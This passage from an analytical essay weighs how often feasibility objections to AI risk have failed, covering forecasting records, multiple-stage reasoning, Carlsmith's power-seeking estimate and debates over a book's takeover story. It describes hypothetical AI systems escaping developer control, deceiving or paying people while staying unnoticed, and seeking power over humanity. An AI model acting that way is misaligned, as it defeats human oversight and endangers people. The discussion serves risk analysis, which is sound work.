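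Mathematics produced the largest surprise. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes for solving seven famous questions, the Millennium Prize Problems, and mathematicians had solved one of them. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving another, or substantially helping to, by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Forecasters with low estimates often made what amounted to method claims. One wrote that a "pattern matching paradigm doesn't extend to the deep creativity required". Another quoted the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about these problems.

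Fifteen months later, OpenAI published a solution to one of them, the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. In November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved another, the Riemann hypothesis. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several proof-checking programs. That July, forecasters on the website Metaculus had expected a proof in the 2040s, and just before the announcement they expected one around 2035. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that many of them hadn't updated their forecasts for some time, so they probably expected a proof a little earlier than that, but nowhere near 2026.

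The experts who gave 10% for 2027 will still score well. The panel's question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute accepts the solution. The Institute's rules require a wait of at least two years after publication, so nothing published in 2026 can count before 2028. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that he gave 2% for 2027 because of this rule, and 40% for 2030. His 2% correctly reflected the rule and had little to do with what AI could do. Fixing a question in advance prevents people from changing it later, but the answer may still not measure what readers care about.

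### Were forecasters wrong in opposite directions?

These results suggest that forecasters underestimate how well AI will do on tests and overestimate how much it will change what people achieve. Mayland argues that AI gains capabilities quickly, but regulation and physical construction delay their use.

The evidence about tests is less one-sided than it looks, because the first forecasts of timing to be proved wrong are bound to be those that predicted too late a date. If a panel expects AI to pass a test in 2030 and it passes in 2025, the error is obvious immediately, but if AI doesn't pass until 2035, nobody can see the error before 2030. This applies to the forecasts about the virology test, the Olympiad medal and the Riemann hypothesis.

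Questions about a score on a fixed date avoid the problem, because forecasts can turn out too high or too low. The tournament had three such questions about AI tests, and the AI 2025 survey had five. Forecasts were too low on five of the eight (MATH, MMLU, QuALITY, Cybench and OSWorld), about right on two and too high on one. These results still suggest that forecasters somewhat underestimated AI, mostly in 2022. The people who did better in the later survey were also unusually bullish about AI, so we can't tell whether forecasters in general had learned from their mistakes.

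The evidence for the opposite error comes mainly from the Active Site trial. Forecasters overestimated how well the group without AI would do too, by a factor of almost two, so part of their mistake was about beginners in a laboratory rather than about AI. The trial was also too small to rule out a substantial benefit from AI. The results for climate technology fit the pattern but don't concern AI. Forecasters greatly underestimated AI companies' revenue, which is evidence against the pattern because that revenue depends on people outside a laboratory paying for the models.

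The five studies also overlap, since the Forecasting Research Institute ran four of them, including LEAP, and all five cover the same few years of unusually fast progress. They reasonably support the claim that experts and superforecasters underestimated AI's test scores. Their only support for the claim that these forecasters overestimate AI's practical effects is one good experiment with a handful of successes.

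Repeating that experiment with 2026 models would be the best check, because Rodriguez and colleagues found that newer models no longer make the mistakes that held the beginners back. If the success rate with AI were 25%, the forecasters' original 27% would look roughly right but too early, and their revised 7% would be another underestimate.

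## How often have such objections failed?

Of the 29 verdicts in the five cases, 11 (38%) were failures. That figure depends heavily on which objections are included. Five of the 11 have no single author or no known date, including the claim that text from a language model can't move people. It is easy to make a group of critics sound more extreme than they were when summarizing their views, and the extreme version is usually the easiest to refute.

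The table keeps only the objections that a particular person or organisation made at a known time, and adds Landgrebe and Smith's general thesis. Six of these 21 objections (29%) failed. The collection is still small and hand-picked, not a sample of what critics have said about AI, so neither percentage estimates how often such objections fail.

| Who and when | Claim | Strength | Verdict | Years to failure |
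|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smalley, by 2003 | Machines of Drexler's kind are impossible | In principle | Still standing | – |
| Kelly, 2008 | No instant discoveries in the first year of a smarter-than-human AI | Dated | Still standing | – |
| LessWrong reader, 2012 | Protein folding is NP-hard, so rapid improvement is unlikely | In principle | Failed for natural proteins | 8 |
| LessWrong participant, 2012 | Beyond existing knowledge, an AI must work at "human-grade speeds" | In principle | Failed for routine experiments | 14 |
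| Motor-protein researcher, 2012 | Precise simulation of a self-replicating machine would take decades or more | Method | Still standing | – |
| LessWrong reader, 2013 | Folding might behave like a secure hash | In principle | Failed | 7 |
| LessWrong reader, 2013 | Designing proteins for arbitrary jobs might run into the hard cases | In principle | Still standing | – |
| Naam, 2014 | Runaway self-improvement is too hard computationally | In principle | Still standing | – |
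| Kalla and Broockman, 2017 | Campaign contact has about zero effect on votes in US general elections | Field | Still standing | – |
| Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023 | Language models might not affect persuasion much | Field | Still standing | – |
| A computational physicist, 2023 | Drexler's machines are at least 60 years away at the current rate | Dated | Still standing | – |
| Rohlf's headlines, 2024 | Language-model agents "cannot" hack websites or exploit one-day flaws | Method | Failed | 2 |
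| Rohlf's text, April 2024 | There is little evidence that models can exploit complex or novel flaws | Dated | Held by its date | – |
| Nimmo, 2024 | AI doesn't solve the problem of distribution | Field | Still standing | – |
| Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2024 | AI does not remove the expertise barrier to biological weapons | Field | Still standing | – |
| NCSC, 2025 | Fully automated advanced attacks are "unlikely to 2027" | Dated | Still standing | – |
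| Simon and Altay, 2025 | AI will not upend democracy "anytime soon" | Dated | Still standing | – |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025 | The social costs of experiments put hard limits on new knowledge | Field | Still standing | – |
| A reader of Schneier's essay, 2025 | Language models only carry out known attacks faster | Method | Failed | 1 |
| Argyle, 2025 | AI is probably not a superhuman persuader | Method | Failed for text conversations | 0.5 |
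| Landgrebe and Smith, 2026 | No machine will ever achieve artificial general intelligence | In principle | Untestable as worded | – |

Some of these verdicts could have gone another way. The reader who raised the secure hash thought it very unlikely, so that failure doesn't reflect badly on anyone. Argyle is treated more harshly than Rohlf, although both were describing the models of the time, because Argyle's review was probably wrong about those models, whereas Rohlf's text was right about the models of April 2024. Most of the conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues later followed up took place in about November 2025, a month before Argyle's review appeared.

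### The nearest things to a proper count

Nobody seems to have counted feasibility objections systematically. The closest attempt covers one critic, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong* (davegoldblatt, 2026) identified 2,218 testable claims in the 474 posts about AI he had published on his Substack since May 2022, and found that he was right more often than wrong on those the evidence could settle.

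Language models made all the judgements, and nobody checked them. In a discussion on frontpage, the project's creator conceded that it was circular to have a language model score claims about language models. Another participant pointed out that the project scored each claim separately, so a true remark counted in Marcus's favour even if he had used it to support a false conclusion. Many of his claims also concern faults in existing products or the finances of AI companies, rather than limits on what any chatbot could do.

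Claims that AI can't do something can also go out of date quickly. *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, a LessWrong post from February 2025, describes errors Marcus attributed to AI that no longer appeared when somebody checked. A count of failed claims therefore depends on whether the scorer uses the models available when Marcus wrote or those available at the time of scoring.

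Researchers have checked futurists' predictions more thoroughly than these objections. *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* describes a project that Karnofsky commissioned from the research company Arb. Arb searched about a third of the nonfiction of the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and scored their predictions for 30 or more years ahead. Of the predictions that were clear enough to judge, Asimov got 44% right, Clarke 47% and Heinlein 32%.

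One of Heinlein's correct predictions was that there would be no time travel. Of the predictions Arb rated as difficult, he got about one in 17 right. Karnofsky thinks the three writers did reasonably well overall, but *Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy* summarises a detailed reply that calls futurists' record quite bad. There is no agreed standard for how often guesses about the distant future should be right.

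There also seems to be no list of people who wrongly said a new technology would bring disaster. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Please someone make a dataset of supposed cases of tech* asks for one. Its author had asked several people in AI safety and found nothing.

### Famous mistakes

People were collecting mistaken claims of impossibility long before language models existed. In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), Clarke used "failure of nerve" to describe experts who had all the relevant facts but refused to accept what followed from them. He cited the astronomer Simon Newcomb, who argued against practical flying machines shortly before the Wright brothers flew. Clarke later turned the lesson into a law, quoted in Brooks (2017), that when a distinguished but elderly scientist says something is impossible, "he is very probably wrong."

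Most of these collections include the physicist Ernest Rutherford. In 1933 he dismissed getting power from the transformation of atoms as "moonshine", and nine years later a nuclear reactor was running in Chicago. He had in mind the methods of the day, which fired particles at atoms and used far more energy than they released, and he was right about those. But his objection didn't hold for atomic power in general, because physicists found a reaction that could sustain itself.

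Clarke based his law on mistakes he went looking for, not on a count of all such claims. Many distinguished scientists, often elderly, said that perpetual motion was impossible, and they were right. Objections about spaceflight have both failed and held up. The radio pioneer Lee de Forest said in 1957 that a crewed voyage to the Moon and back would never occur, but one did 12 years later. Big Think also quotes a 1966 article in *Time* about 82 scientists who agreed that there would be a permanent lunar base well before 2000. Anyone who told them it couldn't be done by then was right, but people rarely quote those objections now. By Arb's count, Clarke himself made 148 wrong predictions and 129 right ones. One of the wrong ones was that robot explorers would be all over Mars by about 1983.

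The same thing happens with AI. A failed objection makes a good story, while one that holds for another year produces no event to report. This bias also affects the table above, which includes several entries because people were still arguing about them years later.

### Allowing for time

Ten of the 21 objections in the table date from 2024 or later, so they have had little time to fail, and in-principle claims can never be confirmed. The percentage of objections that failed does not account for either limitation.

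One remedy is to count claim-years, where one claim watched for one year is one claim-year. In an invented example, ten in-principle claims begin in the same year. Four fail, after two, three, four and five years, and the other six have not failed after six years. The failed claims contribute 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 14 claim-years and the others 6 × 6 = 36, for a total of 50. So far 40% of the claims have failed, and the failure rate is 4 / 50, or 8% per claim-year.

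If someone had counted the same ten claims after only three years, two would have failed, giving a raw figure of 20%, half the later one. Two failures over 29 claim-years (2 + 3 + 8 × 3) is a yearly rate of about 7%. Waiting longer doubled the raw percentage but barely changed the yearly rate.

With only four failures, the true yearly rate in the invented example could be anywhere from about 2% to 20%. The rate also doesn't predict what will happen to the six surviving claims, because some of them may be true, and a true claim of impossibility never fails. If claims kept failing at 8% a year, fewer than one in five of the six would be left after another 20 years, but the failure rate of a mix of true and false claims usually falls as the false ones are disproved.

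The objections in the table haven't behaved that way. Excluding Rohlf's text and Landgrebe and Smith, they had accumulated roughly 125 claim-years by the start of 2026, with two failures, or less than 2% a year. Of the 17 still open then, four failed during 2026, or about 24%. AI did improve very fast that year, but the most recent tests were also new then, and people tend to pick out old objections that a new result has just overturned. The failure dates are also partly a matter of choice. Drug companies' robots were screening compounds by the thousand long before OpenAI and Ginkgo published their experiment, so someone could fairly argue that the 2012 remark about human-grade speeds was wrong from the start.

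### Predictions that came too early

Optimists about AI have a poor record of their own, which critics often cite in support of their objections. Muehlhauser (2016), working for the charity funder Open Philanthropy, went back to the original sources. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon said that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, and it took 40. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that a machine able to set off an explosion of further inventions would arrive in 1978. By 1970 he was making a similar prediction for 1994, give or take ten years. Marvin Minsky, another pioneer, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

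The most quoted example is probably unreliable. A 1970 article in *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as promising a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, but he denied saying it. The article also claimed that a robot was nearly ready to explore the Moon when it could barely get down a straight corridor, and it gave Alan Turing's first name as "Ronald". Muehlhauser concludes that there was plenty of hype in the period, but that people commonly exaggerate it.

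The early optimists were also unrepresentative of the field. Most early papers on AI gave no date for human-level machines, and researchers who expected a long wait had less reason to write about it. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years. The largest group, 42%, thought it would take more than 50 years, which meant after 2022 and looks sensible now.

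Driverless cars are a more recent case. The roboticist Rodney Brooks keeps a list of 20 predictions about them, made in about 2017, mostly by company executives. By the end of 2025, 18 had come due and none had come true (Brooks 2026, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*). His standard is strict, since Waymo was carrying passengers in five American cities with nobody in the driver's seat, though its cars can request advice from a person at a control centre. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, so many cars requested help with dead traffic lights that the staff fell behind, and stationary cars blocked junctions.

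Brooks also published his own predictions on 1 January 2018, many of them in the form "no earlier than" a certain year, and promised to review them every year until 2050. This makes him a much better source than a list of quotations, because he committed to the claims before he knew the outcomes. Most of the predictions whose dates have passed seem to have held. The one most clearly in trouble is that no driverless taxi service would take passengers between arbitrary points in a major American city before 2032. He admits that Waymo's service in San Francisco looked and felt like such a service eight years before that date. He doesn't count this as a miss, because the service has remote staff and its cars are more limited than human drivers in where they stop.

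Brooks was more generous in mid-2026. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026), he lets services with remote staff count against another prediction, that 50 large cities wouldn't have driverless taxis before 2028. Under that rule, his 2032 prediction would hold only because of the awkward stopping places, and an outside judge might well call it a failure. He also scored seven predictions before their dates arrived, which is risky even when the outcome looks certain.

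Molecular machines are also long overdue, as Drexler estimated 2015 and Yudkowsky 2010. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) lists 23 forecasters whose deadlines for AI passed, and all but one had expected things too soon. The result is lopsided partly because the list includes one miss per person and no successes, and because someone who says "never" has set no deadline to miss.

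Both optimists' dates and pessimists' claims of impossibility have often failed. Computer chess took four times as long as Simon predicted, and anyone who thought it would never happen was also wrong. Brooks (2017) quotes the futurist Roy Amara's adage that people overestimate a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. The adage fits chess and driverless cars well but protein structure prediction badly, since most specialists in 2018 did not expect the breakthrough of 2020.

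### Which kinds failed

The failures in the table follow a fairly clear pattern by strength of claim. Three of the four method claims and three of the seven in-principle claims failed, but none of the five field claims or five dated claims did.

Machine translation shows how much the strength of a claim can matter. Muehlhauser describes a 1961 book by the librarian Mortimer Taube, who argued that translation needs intuition and that computers can't have any. Five years later, an official American committee reported that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text and that "none is in immediate prospect". Computers now translate scientific papers routinely, so Taube was wrong. The committee, which ruled out only near-term success, was right, and its claim remained true for decades.

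The three failed method claims all concerned what language models could do with text or code, and all failed within about two years. A forecaster's 2025 remark that pattern matching doesn't extend to deep mathematical creativity also failed in 2026. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) suggests one reason for such mistakes. Researchers often showed that a model failed on certain questions without making clear that the questions were designed to trick it, so readers could mistake one model's weakness for a limit on the whole approach. The paper acknowledges that readers had some excuse, because impressive test scores had so often led to disappointing products.

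Dreyfus may be an exception. Armstrong and colleagues read his 1965 paper as setting a limit on digital computers, which would make it an in-principle claim that has fared badly. Muehlhauser thinks Dreyfus wrote loosely and meant computers programmed with the methods of the time, which relied on hand-written rules. On that reading he made a method claim, and it has held for 60 years, because the systems that succeeded learned from data. The motor-protein researcher's claim about precise simulation has also held so far. Both claims ruled out only one specific way of doing something. "Language models" turned out to be a much looser category, because the models of 2026 could use tools, check their work and run for hours.

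The in-principle claims that failed mostly relied on a theory about something slightly different, as the argument from NP-hardness did. Experts can make this mistake too. In a comment on Aaronson's *On being wrong about AI*, Misha Belkin recalls that in 2010 learning theory seemed to make today's progress impossible "with any methods in the foreseeable future". Aaronson's mistake was milder. In 2009 he said he knew of no principle that ruled out superhuman AI, but that for all he knew it might take thousands of years. He now thinks he demanded evidence from people who expected dramatic change but not from those who expected things to stay as they were.

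The good record of the field claims should be treated with more caution. Four of the five are less than four years old, and together the five have been tested for only about 18 claim-years, so zero failures would not be surprising even if they were no sounder than the rest. The table also leaves out one field claim because it has no single author. That claim failed in autumn 2026, within months of critics raising the doubt, when agents began breaking into poorly protected organisations.

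But field claims have also survived some fair tests. In Active Site's laboratory trial and in Velez and colleagues' experiment with covert persuasion, the kinds of model that had done very well in easier settings made little or no clear difference. A critic who had predicted those results would have deserved credit, and the claims are stronger for having been tested.

Most of the other surviving objections, such as those about votes, well-defended networks and molecular machines, haven't been tested. Objections about hacking exercises and short debates failed quickly partly because researchers can run those tests thousands of times and developers can use the results to improve their models. An objection about something slow, expensive or dangerous to test may last longer because the step really is harder, or only because few people have tried it.

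## Does a scenario fall if one of its steps falls?

If one step in a threat scenario is impossible or very unlikely, as an objection claims, how much that lowers the overall risk depends on whether an alternative could replace the step. A scenario is conjunctive if it needs all of its steps, and disjunctive at any point where one of several alternatives would be enough.

The probability of a conjunctive scenario is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each conditional on the earlier steps having happened. Five steps at 0.8 each give about 0.33, and five at 0.9 give 0.59. If an objection cuts any one of the five steps from 0.8 to 0.1, the whole scenario also becomes eight times less likely, falling from 0.33 to 0.04.

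People who raise feasibility objections usually have something like this in mind, and the reasoning is correct if nothing can replace the step.

### Several ways to take the same step

Now suppose the AI needs a stranger's help, and could get it by persuasion, payment or deception. Each route has a 0.3 chance of working, independently of the others. All three fail with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.34, so the AI gets help with probability 0.66. With the other four steps still at 0.8 each, the whole scenario has a probability of 0.27. If a critic rules out one route, the scenario's probability falls only to 0.21.

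The routes may not be independent, though. Perhaps all three require the AI to stay unnoticed, which has a probability of 0.6, and each route then works half the time. Each route still has a 0.3 chance of working, but the chance that at least one works is lower than before, because they tend to fail together.

| Situation | Probability of the step | Probability of the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| One route, before the objection | 0.80 | 0.33 |
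| One route, after the objection | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Three independent routes | 0.66 | 0.27 |
| Three independent routes, one ruled out | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Three routes with a shared obstacle | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| Shared obstacle, one route ruled out for reasons of its own | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| Shared obstacle that the AI can't overcome | 0 | 0 |

When routes share an obstacle, it also matters why one of them failed. If we learn only that a route doesn't work, the shared obstacle may be what blocked it, so we should lower our estimate of the chance that the AI can stay unnoticed from 0.6 to 0.43. The scenario's probability then falls to 0.13, instead of the 0.18 it would be if we knew the route had failed for an unrelated reason.

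An objector has to show that the scenario needs the step, and that the objection also rules out the alternatives to it. Someone defending the scenario has to show that the alternatives are different enough to count separately. For example, if an AI could persuade, pay or deceive people, those three options may amount to only about one and a half independent chances of success.

If events tend to happen together, the chance that all of them happen is higher than it would be if they were independent, and the chance that at least one happens is lower. Assuming independence therefore underestimates the probability of a scenario that needs every step and overestimates the probability of one that needs only one of several alternatives.

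### Silver's six stages for Trump

In August 2015 Nate Silver, the statistician who founded the forecasting website FiveThirtyEight, gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (Hot Air, 2015) reproduces his reasoning. Silver thought Trump had to survive six stages, from the early free-for-all to a final struggle at the party convention, and gave him a 50% chance at each. Multiplying the six chances together gives about 1.6%.

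By late March 2016 Trump had survived the first four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance that he would survive the other two, but prediction markets put it at 74%. Yudkowsky used the case to illustrate what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone makes an event look unlikely by splitting it into many stages and multiplying probabilities that are too low.

He blames three errors. The most important is forgetting to estimate the chance of passing a late stage on the assumption that the candidate has passed all the earlier ones. A candidate who has won that many contests is probably stronger than he first looked. Suppose, as an invented example, that there was a 20% chance that Trump was a strong candidate, with a 90% chance of surviving each stage, and an 80% chance that he was a weak one, with a 40% chance. His chance at the first stage is then 50%, as Silver said.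 But each success makes it more likely that he is strong, so his chances at the six stages are 50%, 58%, 68%, 77%, 83% and 87%. These multiply to 11%, seven times Silver's figure. After four successes, Trump has a 72% chance of surviving the last two stages.

Silver knew about conditional probability. Yudkowsky's explanation is that people who imagine a surprising success change their minds less than they would if they saw it happen.

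The second error is to overlook other ways of reaching the outcome. A listed stage may also turn out to be unnecessary. As the online entry *multiple stage fallacy* notes, Trump won so many delegates in the fifth stage that he faced no convention fight in the sixth.

The third error comes from people's reluctance to give very high probabilities. Ten stages at 0.8 each multiply to 0.11, while ten at 0.98 multiply to 0.82. Someone who writes 0.8 because 0.98 seems overconfident can make almost any scenario look unlikely by listing enough stages, and a sceptic has a motive to list more.

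Trump's victory doesn't by itself show that 2% was wrong. The 25% implied for the last two stages is easier to fault. The Princeton Election Consortium's *Did data journalism lose* argues that by January 2016 party rules were tilting the contest towards Trump, simply because he had lasted that long. Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* reports that Silver later wrote "we basically got the Republican race wrong". But this is one forecast, which Yudkowsky criticised after most of the results were in. It illustrates how staged estimates can go wrong, but is little evidence of how often they do.

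### Is it a fallacy to multiply?

The multiplication rule is a theorem, so multiplying the correct conditional probabilities gives the probability that all the stages happen, however many there are. Yudkowsky criticises bad inputs and also advises people never to reason this way.

His other example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of how likely cryonics was to work, meaning that people frozen after death could one day be revived. Kaufman replied that all his probabilities were conditional, and that he had left out alternative routes because he thought one path was far more likely than the rest. He also disliked the suggestion that he was a motivated sceptic, since he would have loved cryonics to work. He wanted to see more examples of people using the method, and how they had turned out, before anyone called it a fallacy.

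Readers of the exchange were divided. One recalled that the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, which first identified superforecasters, broke questions into stages all the time. Another thought Kaufman had probably still made the first error without noticing. Kaufman's figures implied about a 3% chance that everything would go well up to and including the freezing. If it did, one likely reason would be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would also make revival more likely. To allow for this properly, Kaufman would have had to reconsider each of about 30 probabilities in light of all the earlier ones.

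That seems right, and it suggests that a forecaster can think seriously about what the world would look like after two or three surprising events, but probably not after 29.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021) takes these problems seriously in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the best-known staged estimate of AI risk, written for Open Philanthropy. The report estimates the chance that by 2070 humanity permanently loses control of its future to AI systems that seek power in ways nobody intended. Each probability below assumes that the premises above it are true.

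| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that makes plans, understands how power works and outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Building systems that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of the systems people use do seek power, causing more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
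| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
| This destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

The product is about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith added that his estimate had risen to more than 10%.

Carlsmith acknowledges that his estimate could be biased, because people may fail to imagine what they would believe if the earlier premises came true, and because adding premises tends to lower the result. To check it, he rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which also multiply to about 5%. He admits that this check is weak, because he was already used to thinking in terms of six premises.

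He defends splitting the argument by saying that the alternative has its own bias. Someone who goes straight to the conclusion, or uses very few premises, can easily overlook how many things have to go wrong. Some events do need many conditions, and a possible bias in one method doesn't show that another is better.

Carlsmith also treated the product of his six probabilities as a lower bound, because an AI could take power without all six premises being true. For instance, a developer with no strong incentive to build such a system might do so out of scientific curiosity. He thought such cases would add only a percentage point or two. The product is a lower bound only if his probabilities are right, and he found them very unstable. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood, and using his high-end figure for every premise gave about 40%.

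Carlsmith's argument allows for alternatives better than a story does, because its fifth premise doesn't specify a route to power. His report discusses several routes, including paying or persuading people, influencing politics and developing new technology. If a critic shows that one of them is impossible, that is a reason to lower the 40% estimate somewhat, but the premise could still be true.

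We can also use his figures to estimate how much of the doubt about a catastrophe is doubt about feasibility. The first premise is mostly about what people can build, and the fifth is partly about what AI could do to humanity. If refuting every feasibility objection raised both to 100%, the total would rise from 5% to about 20%. That is the most it could rise, because the other premises, which concern incentives, design and how people respond, would still have to hold. But a single successful objection can remove nearly all the risk in this model, since cutting the fifth premise from 40% to 4% lowers the total to 0.5%.

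### The opposite mistake

A person can make an event look likely by listing alternative routes to it, just as a sceptic can make it look unlikely by listing stages. If ten independent routes to disaster each have a 10% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65%. Few people would object to 10% as a cautious guess about any single route. But suppose all ten routes depend on one condition that has a 20% chance of holding, and that if it holds, each independently has a 50% chance of succeeding. Each route still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that any of them succeeds is only 20%, and adding more routes would hardly change it.

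People seldom write out this sum. More often, they say there are many paths to catastrophe and leave the reader to imagine the total.

Whether a list counts as stages or alternatives can depend on which outcome someone is trying to explain. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a deliberately absurd example. To survive superintelligent AI for a century, humanity has to survive it every year. A guess of 99% for the chance of surviving each year, which may feel modest, gives a 63% chance of disaster over the century. The stages here are years of survival, so listing too many of them makes a person too pessimistic.

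Harms comes close to the same mistake later in the essay, when he discusses the hope that people would shut down a dangerous AI after a frightening incident. He lists five conditions: the AI has to be scary, and people have to notice, unite against it, win, and ban the technology more or less permanently. He notes that if each has an 80% chance, the chance of all five is about one in three. But people frightened enough to unite and win would be more likely than usual to support a ban, so the five conditions are not independent.

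### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Harms was writing about the most prominent recent argument of this kind, the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI. They define a superintelligence as an AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task, and argue that if anyone builds one with anything like current methods, it will kill everyone. Three chapters tell the story of an AI called Sable, which escapes its developers' control, causes a pandemic, makes itself far more intelligent and invents microscopic self-copying factories.

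Several reviewers treated the book's argument as a series of dependent steps and looked for the weakest one. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* called it "a daisy chain of thought experiments" and unexamined premises. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, pointed out that each obstacle Sable faces is an opportunity to stop it. Better security at AI companies would make it harder for Sable to steal a copy of itself, and better security at laboratories would make the pandemic harder to start.

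Kraus also noticed that Sable's success depends on other people doing very little. Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, yet its developers do no real safety testing, there is no meaningful regulation, and nobody suspects an AI when things go wrong. This objection is stronger than a complaint about one step, because inattention helps Sable at every stage and would help it on most other routes too. The real world already differs from the story in this respect. AISI had been testing leading models for dangerous abilities for years when Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, a result that Williams reported and independent mathematicians confirmed. But testing doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on the results.

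The blogger Bentham's Bulldog assigned a probability to each step, and Harms quotes his estimates. He gave a 90% chance that people will build superintelligent agents at some point, a 30% chance that ordinary training fails to make them safe, a 30% chance that better methods also fail, a 40% chance that nobody shuts the AI down after a near miss, and an 80% chance that it can then defeat humanity. These multiply to 2.6%. He knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and said he had avoided it by making each stage conditional on the ones before.

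Harms replied that saying so isn't enough. Bentham's Bulldog based his optimism about better methods partly on reinforcement learning, which rewards an AI for good behaviour. But anyone who reaches that stage has already assumed that such training failed, so citing it there as a reason for hope counts the same evidence twice.

Two moderate corrections for this criticism can more than triple the total. Suppose that, after ordinary training has failed, better methods also fail with probability 60% instead of 30%, and that people who have missed the problem twice fail to shut the AI down with probability 70% instead of 40%. The total then rises from 2.6% to 9%. These replacement figures are invented, and Harms would choose higher ones.

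Only the last stage, the 20% chance that the AI couldn't defeat humanity, is clearly a feasibility objection. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that the AI might need experiments it couldn't hide, or that no cheap technology for killing everyone exists. Dropping this objection would raise his total from 2.6% to 3.2%. His optimism comes almost entirely from the other stages, so arguing with him about molecular machines would do little to change his estimate.

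### "It's only an illustration"

Yudkowsky and Soares don't present Sable's story as a forecast. *Resources for Part II*, part of the book's online supplement, agrees that any one detailed path is very unlikely, because so many choices go into it. They claim that the outcome is easier to predict than the path, "because many paths lead to the same destination."

This is reasonable to say about some contests. A beginner who plays a strong chess program can be almost certain of losing without being able to predict a single move. If a spectator guesses that the program will win by attacking on the left, and somebody shows that this wouldn't work, the beginner has no reason to feel better, because a program that much stronger would have calculated that too.

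Steps that once seemed essential can also become unnecessary. Harms recalls that people at MIRI used to spend a lot of time debating whether a superintelligence could talk its guards into letting it out of confinement, the question behind the games Yudkowsky played in 2002. Hardly anyone discusses this now, because companies routinely connect their AI systems to the internet. Even a correct proof in 2002 that no machine could talk its way out would be irrelevant to most systems in use today.

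But a defender who points to other routes should still lower their estimate when a critic rules out the published one. Suppose the defender gives an AI a 50% chance of managing some step, and gives the published route a 30% chance of working. If the other routes are independent of it, their combined chance must be about 29%, so the defender should drop from 50% to 29% when the published route is ruled out. Someone who stays at 50% without finding a new route was giving the published one no weight, and so can't have been using its plausibility as evidence.

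If a defender starts at 99%, ruling out the same route lowers that only to 98.6%, so Yudkowsky and Soares can consistently treat an objection to Sable's factories as minor. But all their confidence then has to come from the general claim that a superintelligence would have an overwhelming advantage, which the story illustrates but does not support.

How much one failed route should count against the others also depends on how the writer chose it. If Yudkowsky and Soares had picked the route that was hardest to dispute, its failure would make the others less plausible. According to Harms, they have argued for ideas such as molecular machines because they believe them, even though these ideas sound like science fiction, which hurts their case. He thinks much cruder methods would be enough, such as robots with guns, and an objection to molecular machines doesn't apply to those.

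### Can anything count against it?

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make the most forceful argument that the book's case can't be tested. They mainly criticise its theory of what AI systems will want. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI's friendly behaviour is weak evidence of its real motives, because its developers trained it to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could say the same about a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office, since bringing cookies is compatible with many motives, including murder. Without specific evidence of a plot, they see no reason to believe in one.

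The charge applies less directly to the claim that a superintelligence would find another route. That claim predicts that if someone builds such a system and it wants to defeat humanity, it will. Nobody could safely test this prediction, though it may still be true. But anyone who is so confident in it before it can be tested needs good independent reasons. The chess comparison doesn't provide them, because people learned how strong chess programs are by playing thousands of games against them.

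Barnett and colleagues expect a long period in which AI systems can resist human control in some circumstances but not in others, much as a company like Microsoft is hard to shut down but can't take over the world. During that period, people could watch what goes wrong and correct it. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that success against an AI too weak to win is little evidence of success against one that is strong enough. Even if they are right, failed attempts by weaker systems would show which obstacles actually stop an AI and which it can get around.

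A defender can also make the claim easier to test by saying what every route requires, such as the AI acting unnoticed for months or obtaining a large amount of computing power. Critics can then examine whether an AI could do that.

Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* looks for an obstacle that every route shares. It accepts that superhuman AI may be coming and that controlling its goals may be hard, but denies that intelligence would bring enough power over the physical world. Like Kelly, it argues that even the cleverest planner has to do slow experiments, and it extends this from living things to wars and elections. It also notes that Enrico Fermi and Alan Turing helped to win a war without gaining political power, because governments controlled the resources their ideas needed.

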